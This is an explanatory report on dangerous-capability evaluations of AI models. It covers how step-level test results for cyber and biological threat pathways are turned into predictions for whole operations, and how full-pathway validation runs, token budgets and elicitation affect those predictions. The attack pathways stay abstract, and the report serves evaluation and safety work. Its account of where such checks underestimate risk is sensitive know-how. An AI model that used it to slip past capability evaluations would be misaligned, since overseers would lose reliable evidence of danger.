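# Calibrating component-based predictions of dangerous AI capabilities against full-pathway validation runs

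## Component tests and full-pathway tests of dangerous capabilities

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI system could do something that causes severe harm, or help a person do it. The usual subjects are biological and chemical weapons, attacks on computer networks, and AI systems that do AI research on their own. Developers run these tests before releasing a model and sometimes during training, and some governments run their own. The results inform decisions about whether to release the model and what protections to put around it.

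Evaluators can test for a dangerous capability in two ways. They can split the harmful operation into steps and test each step separately, or they can build a safe copy of the whole operation and have the system attempt it from beginning to end. Separate tests take far fewer resources, so evaluators rely on them, and somebody then has to judge what the step results imply about the whole operation. One proposal for making that judgement more reliable is to run the safe copy a few times, compare the outcome with the prediction based on the step tests, correct the prediction, and check again as models change.

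### A five-step operation

Suppose the harm is the theft of records from a company's network, which takes five steps: find a way in, take control of one machine, map the rest of the network, reach the machine that holds the records, and copy them out. An evaluator tests each step separately, and the model passes each test nine times in ten. Would the model complete the whole theft?

Multiplying the five success rates gives 59 per cent, but that estimate depends on untested assumptions. In each test, the model started from a clean state that the evaluator had set up. In a real attempt, step four starts from the results of step three, including any mistakes, and the model may have lost track of the plan by then. The model might also do better than 59 per cent, because it can go back and try again or because something it found in step two makes step four unnecessary. The five scores alone are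 not enough to determine whether 59 per cent is too high or too low.

The case is simplified, but five steps is a realistic length. In its 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 Instant (the safety report released with the model), OpenAI describes biology questions that cover all five stages of creating a biological threat. The questions test each stage, but nobody attempts the whole process. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a misconfigured computing system that an attacker could exploit only by chaining five independent steps. One frontier model found this route.

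### Pathways, batteries and thresholds

A threat pathway is the ordered set of steps by which an actor could get from a starting point to a specified harm. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025), the evaluator starts with the decision that the evaluation will inform, chooses a kind of threat, narrows it to a concrete scenario, identifies the abilities the scenario requires, and sets the level at which each ability becomes dangerous. In the paper's running example, the decision-maker worries about software developers who already work inside critical infrastructure. These insiders know the target, so they don't need to scout it from outside, and their pathway is shorter than that of an outsider with the same aim.

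A component task tests one step or skill of a threat pathway in isolation. In cybersecurity, these are usually capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system to retrieve hidden text. A component battery is a set of component tasks chosen to cover a threat pathway. Gekker and colleagues note that a battery covering every kind of software vulnerability would be impractical, and they advise evaluators to concentrate on abilities that would make a critical difference to an attacker, such as those needed for known bottlenecks and the most difficult parts of the work. A battery that follows this advice may have no tasks for the steps that everyone considers easy.

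A full-pathway run is one attempt at the whole pathway in a safe stand-in environment. For network attacks, this is usually a cyber range, which is a simulated network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a range called "The Last Ones", which has 32 steps from reconnaissance to control of a corporate network. AISI estimates that the steps would take a person 20 hours. Evaluators choose where a "full" pathway begins. In AISI's ranges the attacker already has access to the network, so the runs don't include gaining that access.

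The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, makes a similar distinction under different names in its report *Frontier Capability Assessments*. Bottleneck assessments test for specific abilities that experts think stand between an actor and severe harm, while threat simulation assessments play out a scenario end to end. In biology, a simulation might have novices attempt a harmless version of a core sequence of laboratory steps, some with the model's help and some without. These categories only loosely match component and full-pathway tests, because a threat simulation need only cover "substantial segments" of a scenario, and the Forum says the line between its two categories is not always precise.

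Both kinds of test depend on elicitation, the effort (prompts, tools, scaffolding, compute) that evaluators put into getting a model to show its full ability. Scaffolding is the software around the model that lets it run commands and work through a task in stages. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) report that other researchers raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate at exploiting one benchmark's buffer overflow flaws from 5 to 71 per cent, with a single attempt at each, by changing the scaffolding. Compute depends on the token budget, the amount of text a model may process in one attempt. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the institute caps its narrow tasks at 2.5 million tokens when it estimates trends, but allows up to 100 million per attempt on its cyber ranges. When budgets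 differ this much, a gap between component results and full runs may reflect the difference in effort as well as the difference in test.

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI says it will halt further development at Critical until it has specified which safeguards would be sufficient. One way for a model to reach High in cybersecurity is to automate operations end to end against "reasonably hardened targets". That condition describes a whole pathway, so a developer with only component scores has to infer from them whether the model meets it.

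### What each kind of test can show

Component tasks are quick to run, so evaluators can give the same set to every new model, with several attempts per task, and compare scores over time. According to the Frontier Model Forum, current bottleneck assessments take between a few days and a couple of weeks, even for models close to a threshold, and longer if the results are worrying. A low score also points to a particular skill, which helps developers see what is holding a model back or which step a safeguard should protect.

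Component tests don't measure whether a model can join the steps of an operation. *CyScenarioBench*, a working paper from Irregular, a company that builds security tests for AI models, reports that models often do well on individual tasks but fail to put them in sequence or to recover from errors caused by their own earlier actions. Irregular concludes that testing only individual tasks underestimates operational risk. But the failure it describes would lead to overestimates, because a model that passes every task but cannot join them is less capable of the operation than its scores suggest. Component tests do sometimes underestimate capability, but for other reasons, such as when a model can find a way around a step it failed.

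Planning is especially hard to test with a battery of component tests because it belongs to no single step. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes a scheme for rating the difficulty of attack scenarios. Evaluators score each step on five abilities, including reconnaissance and staying hidden, but give planning and orchestration one score for the whole scenario. A battery built one step at a time will not test planning unless evaluators add a task that spans several steps.

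Full-pathway runs test planning, hand-offs between steps and recovery from mistakes, because the model has to work through the whole pathway. They are also slow and expensive. In May 2026 AISI had only two cyber ranges, so it left them out of its estimates of how fast the length of cyber tasks that models can complete is growing. It typically gave the leading models ten attempts at a range. Studies with human participants, such as those in biology, cost even more. The Frontier Model Forum calls threat simulations "extremely resource intensive" and doubts that running one for every model would be feasible or even insightful.

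A failed full run can also be hard to interpret, because an attempt that stops at step two gives the evaluator no information about steps three to five. In AISI's "Cooling Tower", a range about attacks on industrial control systems, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so AISI drew no firm conclusion about its ability on the industrial part. Component tasks for the later steps would have provided the missing evidence.

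Full runs also differ from real attacks. AISI's ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so they are easier to attack than a well-guarded company. The Forum points out that organisers of biology studies remove some of an attacker's obstacles by giving participants a clear goal, a laboratory and the materials. Full runs can therefore correct a component-based estimate of success in the test environment, but they don't show whether that success would carry over to a real attack.

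### The assumption behind testing by proxy

Evaluators who test separate steps are using proxies for the harmful task. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the reasoning behind this approach. Evaluators list the ways a system could cause harm, design proxy tasks for them, and try to get the model to do those tasks. If the model succeeds, they take some action, such as holding back the release. If it fails, they conclude that it probably lacks the dangerous ability and is safe to deploy. That conclusion holds only if a model must be able to do the proxy task to do the harmful one. In the five-step theft, failing the test for step four rules out the theft only if there is no way around step four.

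Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think evaluators might be able to defend the assumption for human misuse if they know the possible routes as well as an attacker would. They see no clear way to defend it for AI systems that act on their own, which might find routes no person would think of. The argument also needs adequate elicitation, since a model may fail a proxy only because the evaluators did not try hard enough to draw out its abilities. In their other 2024 paper, Barnett and Thiergart point out that a system that barely fails every component task looks safe, yet could plausibly pick up what it lacks from the material in front of it during a real attempt.

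Evaluators assume that a model that fails a component task cannot complete the full operation, but passing every task does not show that it can. OpenAI's system card, for example, describes excelling on all three of its cybersecurity tests as "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating. As models pass more component tasks, evaluators can draw fewer conclusions from failure, and the open question becomes whether a model that can do every step can also complete the whole operation.

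The Frontier Model Forum discusses the same problem as one of validity, meaning that a test accurately measures the ability it is meant to measure and gives reliable evidence about risk. It says the validity of bottleneck assessments depends on experts picking the right bottlenecks and setting the difficulty well, often by comparison with human specialists. It concedes that experts can pick the wrong bottlenecks, so a model that fails a test of devising new biological threats might still help an attacker in ways that nobody tested. It mostly recommends careful design and documentation. Barnett and Thiergart go further and want regulators to make developers publish their assumptions and justify them to outside experts. They also say development should stop if the justification is inadequate.

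Both camps can check their claims against full-pathway runs. If a model completes the pathway after failing one of the component tasks, either that task was not necessary or the evaluators under-elicited the model on it. A series of failed runs is weaker evidence that a model cannot complete the pathway, because better elicitation might have changed the result. Runs along one pathway also cannot rule out another that the evaluators never thought of, so the proposal does not answer that part of Barnett and Thiergart's objection.

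### The proposal in four moves

1. Evaluators run the component battery and calculate from the results how often the model would complete the whole pathway. This figure is the component-based prediction.
2. They run the whole pathway a few times with the same model. A full-pathway run that serves to check a prediction is a validation run.
3. They compare the two and correct the estimate. If the prediction was 59 per cent and the model succeeded in three runs out of ten, the estimate should probably come down, though ten runs leave a lot of room for chance. They can then apply the correction to later component results without running the whole pathway each time.
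4. They repeat the validation runs when the model changes enough to put the correction in doubt. A new release is the obvious occasion, but a new model checkpoint (a saved version of a model at one point in its training) can be enough: a later checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview completed "Cooling Tower", which the earlier one had not.

A developer would want calibrated predictions from component tests because it has to judge models more often than it can run full pathways. In its framework, OpenAI gives this reason for relying on evaluations that scale to frequent releases, alongside "periodic deeper dives that validate those scalable evaluations". Gekker and colleagues observe that a test that misses a dangerous ability can lead to a risky decision, while one that is too strict restricts useful models needlessly and erodes trust in later warnings. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an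 era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) reported preliminary evidence that Astra, a model still in development, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Calibration would also appeal to regulators, because an outside reviewer can audit a written prediction and the runs that tested it much more easily than a table of component scores with an expert's verdict.

Parts of this already exist. OpenAI runs capture-the-flag challenges and a cyber range on the same models, but its system card reports them as separate indicators and does not use one to predict the other. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* likewise covers both isolated challenges and multi-stage scenarios for a single model. The Frontier Model Forum comes closest to stating the proposal in print. It says that data from threat simulations, when available, can help calibrate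 bottleneck thresholds by showing which bottleneck scores go with dangerous ability in more realistic settings. It does not say how many simulations that would take or how long the calibration would remain valid. No developer or evaluator appears to have published a programme that includes all four moves.

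## How component results become a prediction for the whole pathway

Evaluators can turn the step rates from a component battery into a component-based prediction in several ways. All of them multiply probabilities, but they differ in where the probabilities come from and what they assume about the pathway.

### The product rule

Suppose the evaluator of the five-step theft gets less even results than nine out of ten at every step. The model finds a way into the network in 0.9 of its attempts, takes control of a machine in 0.8, maps the network in 0.7, reaches the machine that holds the records in 0.9, and copies them out in 0.8. The product rule multiplies the five rates:

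0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.36

The component-based prediction is that about 36 in 100 full-pathway runs would succeed. An evaluator who tested only the hardest step, mapping the network, would know only that the success rate for a single pass through the pathway is at most 0.7, because a pass cannot succeed more often than its weakest step does.

The product of the step success rates shrinks quickly as a pathway gets longer. If an agent gets each step right 99 times in 100, its chance of getting every step right falls below one half at 69 steps, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). Small errors in the step rates also distort the prediction more on longer pathways. Over 32 steps, the length of AISI's range "The Last Ones", a rate of 0.95 per step predicts success in 19 per cent of runs, and a rate of 0.9 predicts 3 per cent. An evaluator who gives the model ten attempts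 at each task is unlikely to be able to tell 0.95 from 0.9.

By the chain rule of probability, the product rule is exact if each step's success rate is measured in runs where every earlier step succeeded. Component tasks instead measure how often the model completes each step from a clean start. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) includes a proof that step-by-step confidence estimates can be perfectly calibrated while their product is too high or too low for the whole run. For example, if two steps each succeed half the time, the product is one quarter, but the true figure is one half if the steps always succeed together and zero if they never do.

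### The milestone method

Multiplying the success rates of individual steps is most useful when success is rare. If a pathway has five steps and the model completes each step one time in five, it completes the whole pathway once in 3,125 tries. An evaluator who ran the full pathway a few dozen times would almost certainly see only failures, but ten attempts at each step would produce about two successes per step.

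Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the milestone method in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). They split a task into milestones, which are checkable steps that the agent must pass in order. For each milestone, they build a prepared state in which the earlier work appears to be already done, and run the agent from there several times. Then they multiply the success rates. Each rate describes a milestone with the earlier ones complete, so the product follows the chain rule of probability, provided that the prepared states resemble those the agent would have reached by itself. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) connects the method to multilevel splitting, a technique for estimating rare probabilities that goes back to Kahn and Harris's 1951 work on particle transmission.

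Phuong and colleagues based their prepared states on solutions written by people. In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) used the agent's own work. They picked a random transcript from the successful attempts at one milestone and had the agent continue from there to the next. The agent had only the messages left over from that attempt, so the more it had used on the first milestone, the fewer it had for the second. These states are closer to what a full run would produce, because a person's solution may be tidier than anything the model would write, or follow an approach the model would not have chosen. But the hardest milestones may have no successful attempts to reuse.

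Højmark and colleagues also prove that the milestone estimate has lower variance than an estimate from full runs, as long as the milestones are necessary parts of the task. The reduction is larger when success is rarer. With 100 attempts at each milestone, compared with 100 full runs, the variance is more than a hundred times smaller for the pathway with five steps at one in five, but only about a third smaller for the theft, which has a predicted success rate of 0.36. The method therefore loses most of its statistical advantage as models get good at a pathway, but it still needs the same assumptions. Højmark and colleagues also found that it underestimated success on many realistic tasks.

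Phuong and colleagues report an uncertainty interval as well as a product. For each milestone, they start from a uniform prior, which treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and update it with the results. They then multiply the updated distributions to get a distribution for the whole task. The upper end they report is the value that the true success rate has a 97.5 per cent probability of falling below. This bound is above zero even when the agent never succeeds. On "Implement paper", one of a set of tasks on whether an AI system could sustain and spread itself, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unguided attempts at each of four milestones. The product of the observed success rates would be zero, and the reported upper bound is below 1 in 2,700.

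That is a strong claim to draw from forty short attempts. If a model instead failed forty full runs, one uniform prior for the whole task would give an upper bound of about 1 in 12. Part of the difference comes from the failures, which show that the agent is weak at four separate places, and part comes from the priors. Four uniform priors imply an average success rate of 1 in 16 before anyone has run the agent, and dividing the same task into eight milestones would make that 1 in 256.

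The priors also matter for a model that does well. Suppose the evaluator tests each step of the theft ten times and sees 9, 8, 7, 9 and 8 successes. A uniform prior turns nine successes out of ten into an average rate of 10/12, or 0.83, and also pulls the other rates towards one half. The product of these averages is 0.26, compared with 0.36 for the simple product of the observed rates, and the middle 95 per cent of the product's distribution runs from about 0.1 to about 0.46. With 100 attempts per step and the same observed rates, the product of the averages would be 0.35. An evaluator with few attempts per step should therefore expect the prediction to depend on whether it uses the simple product or the uniform prior, and should choose between them before seeing any validation runs.

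### Expert best-of-N

If the agent cannot pass a milestone at all, Phuong and colleagues use a method called expert best-of-N. Each time the agent has to act, the evaluators draw N responses from the model and sort them from most to least probable under the model. A human expert goes down the list and picks the first one that would make progress. If the expert picks the i-th response, the evaluators record log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help, which divides the estimated success rate by i(i + 1). For example, picking the top response adds one bit and halves the estimate, while picking the third adds about 3.6 bits and divides it by 12.

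The main flaw is that the formula counts a bit of help even for the top response. Højmark and colleagues point out that where almost any response would make progress, the estimate should hardly change, but the formula halves it anyway, so ten trivial steps would divide it by 1,024. They also argue that no other formula could turn bits of help into a success rate in general, because an evaluator could add trivial steps to an easy task until it needed as many bits as a hard one. In their tests, the method's estimates fell far below the actual success rates. Counting bits may still help evaluators see whether a new model needs less help than the last one on the same task, but it is a poor basis for a prediction that full runs are supposed to check.

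### The number of attempts

The 0.36 for the theft is the chance of success for an agent that tries each step once and stops at the first failure, which few agents do. If the agent can start the whole operation over once, its chance of success rises to 0.59. If it can retry each failed step once without losing its earlier progress, its chance rises to 0.82, because a retry raises the success rate of a step from 0.7 to 0.91, for example. Both figures assume that a second try succeeds as often as a first one.

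Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues work out how the number of attempts affects the risk when each success is unlikely. In their model, a task has k milestones, the agent passes each with probability p, and it has B attempts in total. An attempt is one try at one milestone, so passing four milestones without a failure uses four attempts.

If every failure sends the agent back to the start, its chance of completing the task is about Bpᵏ, because it needs k successes in a row, which has probability pᵏ, and such a run could begin at about B points. If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, the chance is about (Bp)ᵏ/k!, because any k successes among the B attempts are enough and there are about Bᵏ/k! ways to choose them. These approximations hold when p is small, B is large, and the expected number of successes (if the agent keeps its progress) or complete passes (if it doesn't) is far below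 one.

With four milestones, doubling the number of attempts doubles the risk if each failure sends the agent back to the start, and multiplies it by 16 if failures don't set the agent back. With a single checkpoint halfway, doubling the attempts multiplies the risk by four.

The paper applies this to the "Implement paper" result, which had ten failures at each of four milestones. It calculates how many attempts an agent could have in deployment before these forty failures stop supporting the claim, at 97.5 per cent confidence, that its completion risk is at most 1 per cent. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the limit is 169 attempts by an algebraic bound, and 185 by a computer-assisted proof that calculates the risk more exactly. If the agent keeps its progress, the limit is 10.

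These numbers come from assuming the highest success rates that the evidence allows. If the agent's true rate is about 0.088 at every milestone, forty straight failures still have a 2.5 per cent chance of happening. An agent with that rate passes four milestones in a row about once in 16,600 tries. Its risk exceeds 1 per cent only if it has more than 166 places to start such a run, and 169 attempts give it 166. An agent that keeps its progress needs only four successes in total, and its chance of getting them is above 1 per cent with eleven attempts.

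Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues repeat the calculation for other sets of results, with the same risk limit and confidence level. In each row below, the agent failed every attempt in the evaluation.

| Milestones | Failures at each milestone | Attempts supported if a failure resets the agent | Attempts supported if the agent keeps its progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | 169 | 10 |
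| 4 | 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 4 | 40 | 37,061 | 37 |
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| 6 | 10 | 222,455 | 31 |

More testing is of limited help if the agent keeps its progress after a failure. Going from 10 to 40 failures per milestone raises the supported number of attempts from 10 to 37 for such an agent, but more than two hundredfold for an agent that always has to start again. An evaluator who makes the wrong assumption about what the agent loses when it fails could therefore misjudge the supported number of attempts by several orders of magnitude, and collecting more evidence of the same kind would widen the gap.

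Real intrusions fall between the extremes. An attacker who fails to reach the records usually still controls the machine he started from, but he may lose all his progress if the failure alerts the defenders. On AISI's undefended ranges, an agent probably loses little besides tokens when an attempt fails, so predictions for those ranges should lean towards the case in which the agent keeps its progress. Any component-based prediction needs to state how many attempts it allows and what the agent loses when one fails. Otherwise, it is unclear which result in a validation run would match the prediction.

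### Risk models that use expert judgement

The methods so far start from tests of the steps themselves. Often, though, evaluators have only general benchmark scores and are worried about a human attacker who uses the model for help. In that case, some researchers ask experts to translate the scores into probabilities for each step. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did this for nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by governments.

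Each of their models starts from a baseline, an estimate of the risk from attackers who get no real help from AI. It includes the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success at each step, and the damage from a successful attack. The researchers drew these numbers from threat reports and past cases, and an expert reviewed each model. They took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 objectives, called tactics. They kept a tactic in a scenario if failing at it would stop the attack.

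The models' second input is benchmark scores from Cybench, which has 40 capture-the-flag challenges, and BountyBench, which has 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report flaws. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty, so that an AI model's score becomes the hardest task it can complete. For Cybench, they ranked tasks by how long the fastest human team took. This ranking is a simplification, because the order of difficulty differs between AI models.

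Experts connect the benchmark scores to the steps by looking at a benchmark task and estimating how likely an attacker would be to succeed at a particular step with help from a model that can solve it. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. For each question, an expert gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a degree of confidence that the truth lay between those two values. The experts then discussed their answers in a workshop and gave a second round of estimates. A single scenario, ransomware against small businesses, required 50 estimates per expert in each round, covering ten quantities at five levels of difficulty. To save effort, the researchers skipped any step that attackers already completed at least 85 per cent of the time without AI.

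Human experts produced the estimates for that scenario only. For the other eight, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced them while playing five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

A Bayesian network combines the estimates. It is a diagram of linked variables in which each variable's probability depends on the ones that point to it, and here the benchmark scores point to the steps. The experts estimate the probability that each tactic succeeds if the previous one succeeded, and the network multiplies these probabilities along the attack. If a tactic requires several techniques, the network multiplies their probabilities too. Unlike the plain product rule, it can also allow for more than one way to complete a step. If any one technique is enough and the attacker can try them all, it uses P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B), so two techniques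 that each work half the time give 0.75. Another rule covers an attacker who can try only one.

The computer then draws values from the experts' ranges many times, using one expert's estimates for each draw. This gives a distribution for the probability of a successful attack and another for the expected yearly loss in dollars. In seven of the nine scenarios, the modeled expected loss was higher with the best AI systems of the time than without AI. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

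These figures depend on judgement at almost every point. The researchers sometimes set the success rate for scouting the target at 100 per cent, because an attack cannot begin without it, and account for its quality in the later steps. Experts give one probability for a tactic even if the attacker has to use it several times, although the second use may be easier than the first. Neither benchmark tests social engineering, so the estimates for deceiving people are based on how well a model hacks software. Conditioning each tactic only on the previous one is also a simplification, which is valid if success at one tactic implies success at all the earlier ones, or if the earlier ones have no further effect on what comes next.

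In the ransomware scenario, the predicted risk depended heavily on who made the estimates. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average, and never differed by more than 15 per cent. But the simulated experts' estimates for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower, and the increase in total risk implied by the human experts' estimates could be more than ten times larger than that implied by the simulated experts' estimates. One human expert, asked how much AI would raise a number, gave a figure three times lower than the baseline. The probabilities look more dependable than the quantities, and they are also what a validation run could help to check.

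The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes four checks on the simulated experts. They test whether the estimates follow the difficulty of Cybench tasks, whether harder benchmark tasks lead to higher estimates for an attack step, whether the estimates move in the right direction when the attacker or the defender gets stronger, and how the estimates compare with those of human experts. All four are sensible tests of consistency, but none compares an estimated attack probability with an observed one.

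A full-pathway run by an autonomous agent would fill only part of that gap, because these probabilities describe a human attacker with AI help. Checking them directly would take an experiment in which people attempt the attack in a safe environment, some with the model and some without. Murray and colleagues agree that such experiments would be the best evidence, but add that they are costly, that nobody could run a realistic one with the most capable state attackers, and that the experiments can only test existing AI systems. The benchmark approach lets them estimate the risk from future systems, but nobody can check those estimates yet.

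The approach is also used outside cybersecurity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes work by Righetti that combines historical studies, expert judgement and forecasting to turn capability evaluation results into probabilities and damage estimates for bioterrorism.

### The assumptions a validation run would test

Most of these methods share five assumptions. If one fails, the prediction can be far off even when every step rate is accurate.

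1. The list of steps is complete. A missing step, something the pathway requires that no component task tests, makes the prediction too high. If the theft also required the model to recover from a dropped connection, and it managed that half the time, the true figure would be 0.18 instead of 0.36.

2. The order of the steps is fixed. The milestone method counts only the sequence that the evaluator wrote down. Højmark and colleagues give the example of debugging a large program, where several bugs would be reasonable ones to fix first. If the agent can succeed by taking the steps in another order, the prediction is too low.

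3. Each step is necessary. If the model always found a map of the network on the first machine it controlled, the step with the 0.7 rate would drop out and the prediction for the theft should be 0.52. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues rule out skipped milestones and alternative routes by assumption, so their limits on the number of attempts do not apply to an agent that finds a shortcut.

4. The steps succeed or fail independently. The five rates for the theft leave a wide range open without this assumption. If no run ever had trouble with more than one step, the failures would add up to 90 per cent of runs and only 10 per cent would succeed. If the troubles always fell in the same runs, 70 per cent would succeed. The product, 36 per cent, is one point between these limits. The error can be large in practice: on the harmless software workflows of *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), independent steps would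 have given GPT-5.5 about a 35 per cent success rate over 20 steps, and it achieved 72.7 per cent, although lenient grading of the long runs probably explains some of the gap.

5. The transport assumption holds, meaning that success rates from prepared states also apply to the states an agent reaches by itself. The prediction is too high if the evaluator's states are cleaner than the agent's own, and too low if the agent picks up useful information on the way that the prepared state leaves out.

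Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues need a strict version of the transport assumption. Whatever has happened so far in a deployment, the agent's chance of passing the next milestone must be no higher than the rate in the evaluation. It is not enough for this to hold on average. Suppose every attempt succeeds when some hidden feature of the situation is present, which happens one time in ten, and fails otherwise. An evaluator who tests two milestones separately would measure a rate of 0.1 for each and predict 0.01 for the pair, but the agent would complete both one time in ten. The strict version also fails if the agent gets better with practice. Testing from prepared states cannot reveal these problems, however many attempts the evaluator makes, because the agent never reaches a milestone through its own earlier work.

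In a validation run, the agent reaches step four with whatever it produced in steps one to three, in an order it chose, and has to deal with anything the evaluator left off the list. The run tests all five assumptions together, so a match with the prediction does not confirm each of them. If the evaluator's list for the theft omitted a step with a success rate of 0.7 and included mapping the network, which the agent never needed, the two errors would cancel exactly, and the full runs would succeed 36 per cent of the time, as predicted.

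## What a full-pathway validation run involves

A validation run can check a component-based prediction only if both involve the same pathway, system, help and resources. Evaluators therefore have to make several design choices before the first run and record them with the prediction.

### The pathway and the environment

The run has to start and end where the component battery does. If the evaluator of the five-step theft uses a simulated network in which the attacker is already inside, as in AISI's ranges, the run skips the first step, finding a way in. The evaluator should then compare the result with the product of the other four rates, 0.40, instead of the product of all five, 0.36. The difference is small here, but it would be large if the skipped step were the hardest one.

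Evaluators can also work up to the whole pathway in stages. In *CyScenarioBench*, Irregular defines three levels of test:

- Task-level tests measure a single skill, such as writing a piece of code. They involve no sequencing or adaptation.
- Path-level tests cover several steps along one branch of an attack tree, a diagram of the possible routes to a goal and the conditions for each step. They measure planning and decision-making over a long stretch of work, but only for part of the operation.
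- Campaign-level tests simulate a full attack, with several possible routes, obstacles and uncertainty. They measure whether the model can complete the operation, adapt and recover. They are hard to design, and they lose their value if the scenario leaks into a model's training data.

A campaign-level test is a full-pathway run. Path-level tests help evaluators find where a model does worse on a sequence of steps than its success rates on the separate steps would imply. In the theft, the rates for steps two to four multiply to 50 per cent. If a model completes those three steps in a row only 30 per cent of the time, the evaluator knows, before doing a full run, that something goes wrong in that stretch.

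The stand-in environment should be realistic enough to include the obstacles that matter, and new enough that the model cannot rely on memory. The company Irregular starts from real cyber incidents and works out what decisions and constraints the attackers faced. It turns these into an attack tree and builds a new network around it. Its environments include monitoring tools that respond to the intruder and simulated employees who differ in how easily they fall for deception. Irregular keeps the scenarios private.

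Irregular lists several limitations of its method. No simulation reproduces all the complexity, defences and human behaviour of a working company. Irregular's measurements of how errors build up over a long run are coarse and may miss a gradual decline. The benchmark does not yet properly cover several AI agents working together, or how a model's settings affect its performance. The working paper is a draft that Irregular may revise.

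### Help, tools and the token budget

Evaluators should put the same effort into eliciting the model's abilities in the component tests and in the full runs. If they spend weeks improving the scaffolding for the component tasks but use a standard agent on the range, the full runs will fall short of the prediction, and the shortfall will look like a drop in success caused by joining the steps together. If they then lower later predictions to match, they may judge a dangerous model to be safe. Putting more effort into the range than into the components would hide a real drop of this kind.

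The token budget alone can greatly change a model's success rate. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) compared up to 12 frontier models on seven benchmarks, with far larger budgets than evaluators normally allow. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased the success rate by about 12 percentage points. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, raising it from 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 points. In cybersecurity, all ten models tested on isolated challenges were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens, and three of the five tested on AISI's 32-step range were still improving at 100 million. Newer models usually did better at large budgets, so a budget mismatch that hardly matters for one generation of models can distort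 the comparison for the next.

Setting the same token limit for component tasks and full runs doesn't match their budgets. If each of the range's 32 steps had its own component task with a limit of 50 million tokens, the prediction would describe an agent that could use up to 1.6 billion tokens. In a full run the agent has 100 million, or about 3 million per step. The real difference is smaller because easy steps use far less than their limit, but the limits alone aren't enough to tell how much smaller.

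An evaluator could make a fairer prediction by recording how many tokens each component attempt used. For each step of the pathway, a program would draw recorded attempts at random until it drew a success, adding their tokens to the run's total. The simulated run would succeed if it completed every step before using 100 million tokens. The share of successes over thousands of simulated runs would predict the success rate of an agent with the range's token budget, provided that failed attempts have no effect on the agent's run beyond using tokens. McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators report performance as a curve against compute instead of a single score, and such curves for the component tasks would supply most of the data for this simulation.

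The comparison should include some differences between short and long attempts. When the text the model is working with exceeds 130,000 tokens, McFadyen and colleagues' software replaces the earlier part of the attempt with a summary written by the model. A short component attempt may never reach that limit, but a run of 100 million tokens is likely to pass it repeatedly, and a password from step three may be missing from the summary by step twenty. That loss is part of the difficulty of integrating the steps. The evaluator should use the same summarising method in both kinds of test, but should not try to remove its effect from the full runs.

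Feedback is another form of help. McFadyen and colleagues ran their non-cyber benchmarks in two ways. In one, the system told the model whether each answer was correct, and in the other, only that the answer had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, allowing repeated answers added 25.2 points with the correctness signal and 9.3 points without it. In AISI's cyber tests, the agent is told whether it has completed the task but gets no signal for partial progress. Under this rule, an agent would get confirmation after every step of a component battery but only at the end of a full run. Evaluators could withhold the signal in the component tests, although an attacker can often see whether a step has worked.

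### Attempts and scoring

AISI usually does ten runs on a range, which gives only a rough estimate of the success rate. The number of runs needed depends on how large an error in the prediction the evaluators need to detect. Evaluators also have to define an attempt. On a range, it is a single run in which the agent can retry steps until its tokens run out. In a study with human participants, it may be several weeks of work. The prediction has to allow for the same number of retries as the attempt does.

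Evaluators can score a run's final outcome, the milestones it passes, or both. The prediction is about the final outcome, so testing it requires that score. But if the model never completes the pathway, evaluators need milestones to tell whether it stopped at the first step or nearly finished. Milestones also show how often the model passes each step from a state that it reached by itself. Suppose the model passes step four in nine out of ten component tests, but in only four of the eight full runs that reach it. That is evidence against the transport assumption at step four.

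The average number of milestones completed is harder to interpret. Milestones differ in difficulty, so a model that has completed half of them may be much less than halfway to the goal. A model that finds a shortcut may also skip milestones and still succeed. Evaluators should choose the scoring rule before the runs so that they can't pick whichever score agrees best with the prediction.

### AISI's simulated corporate network

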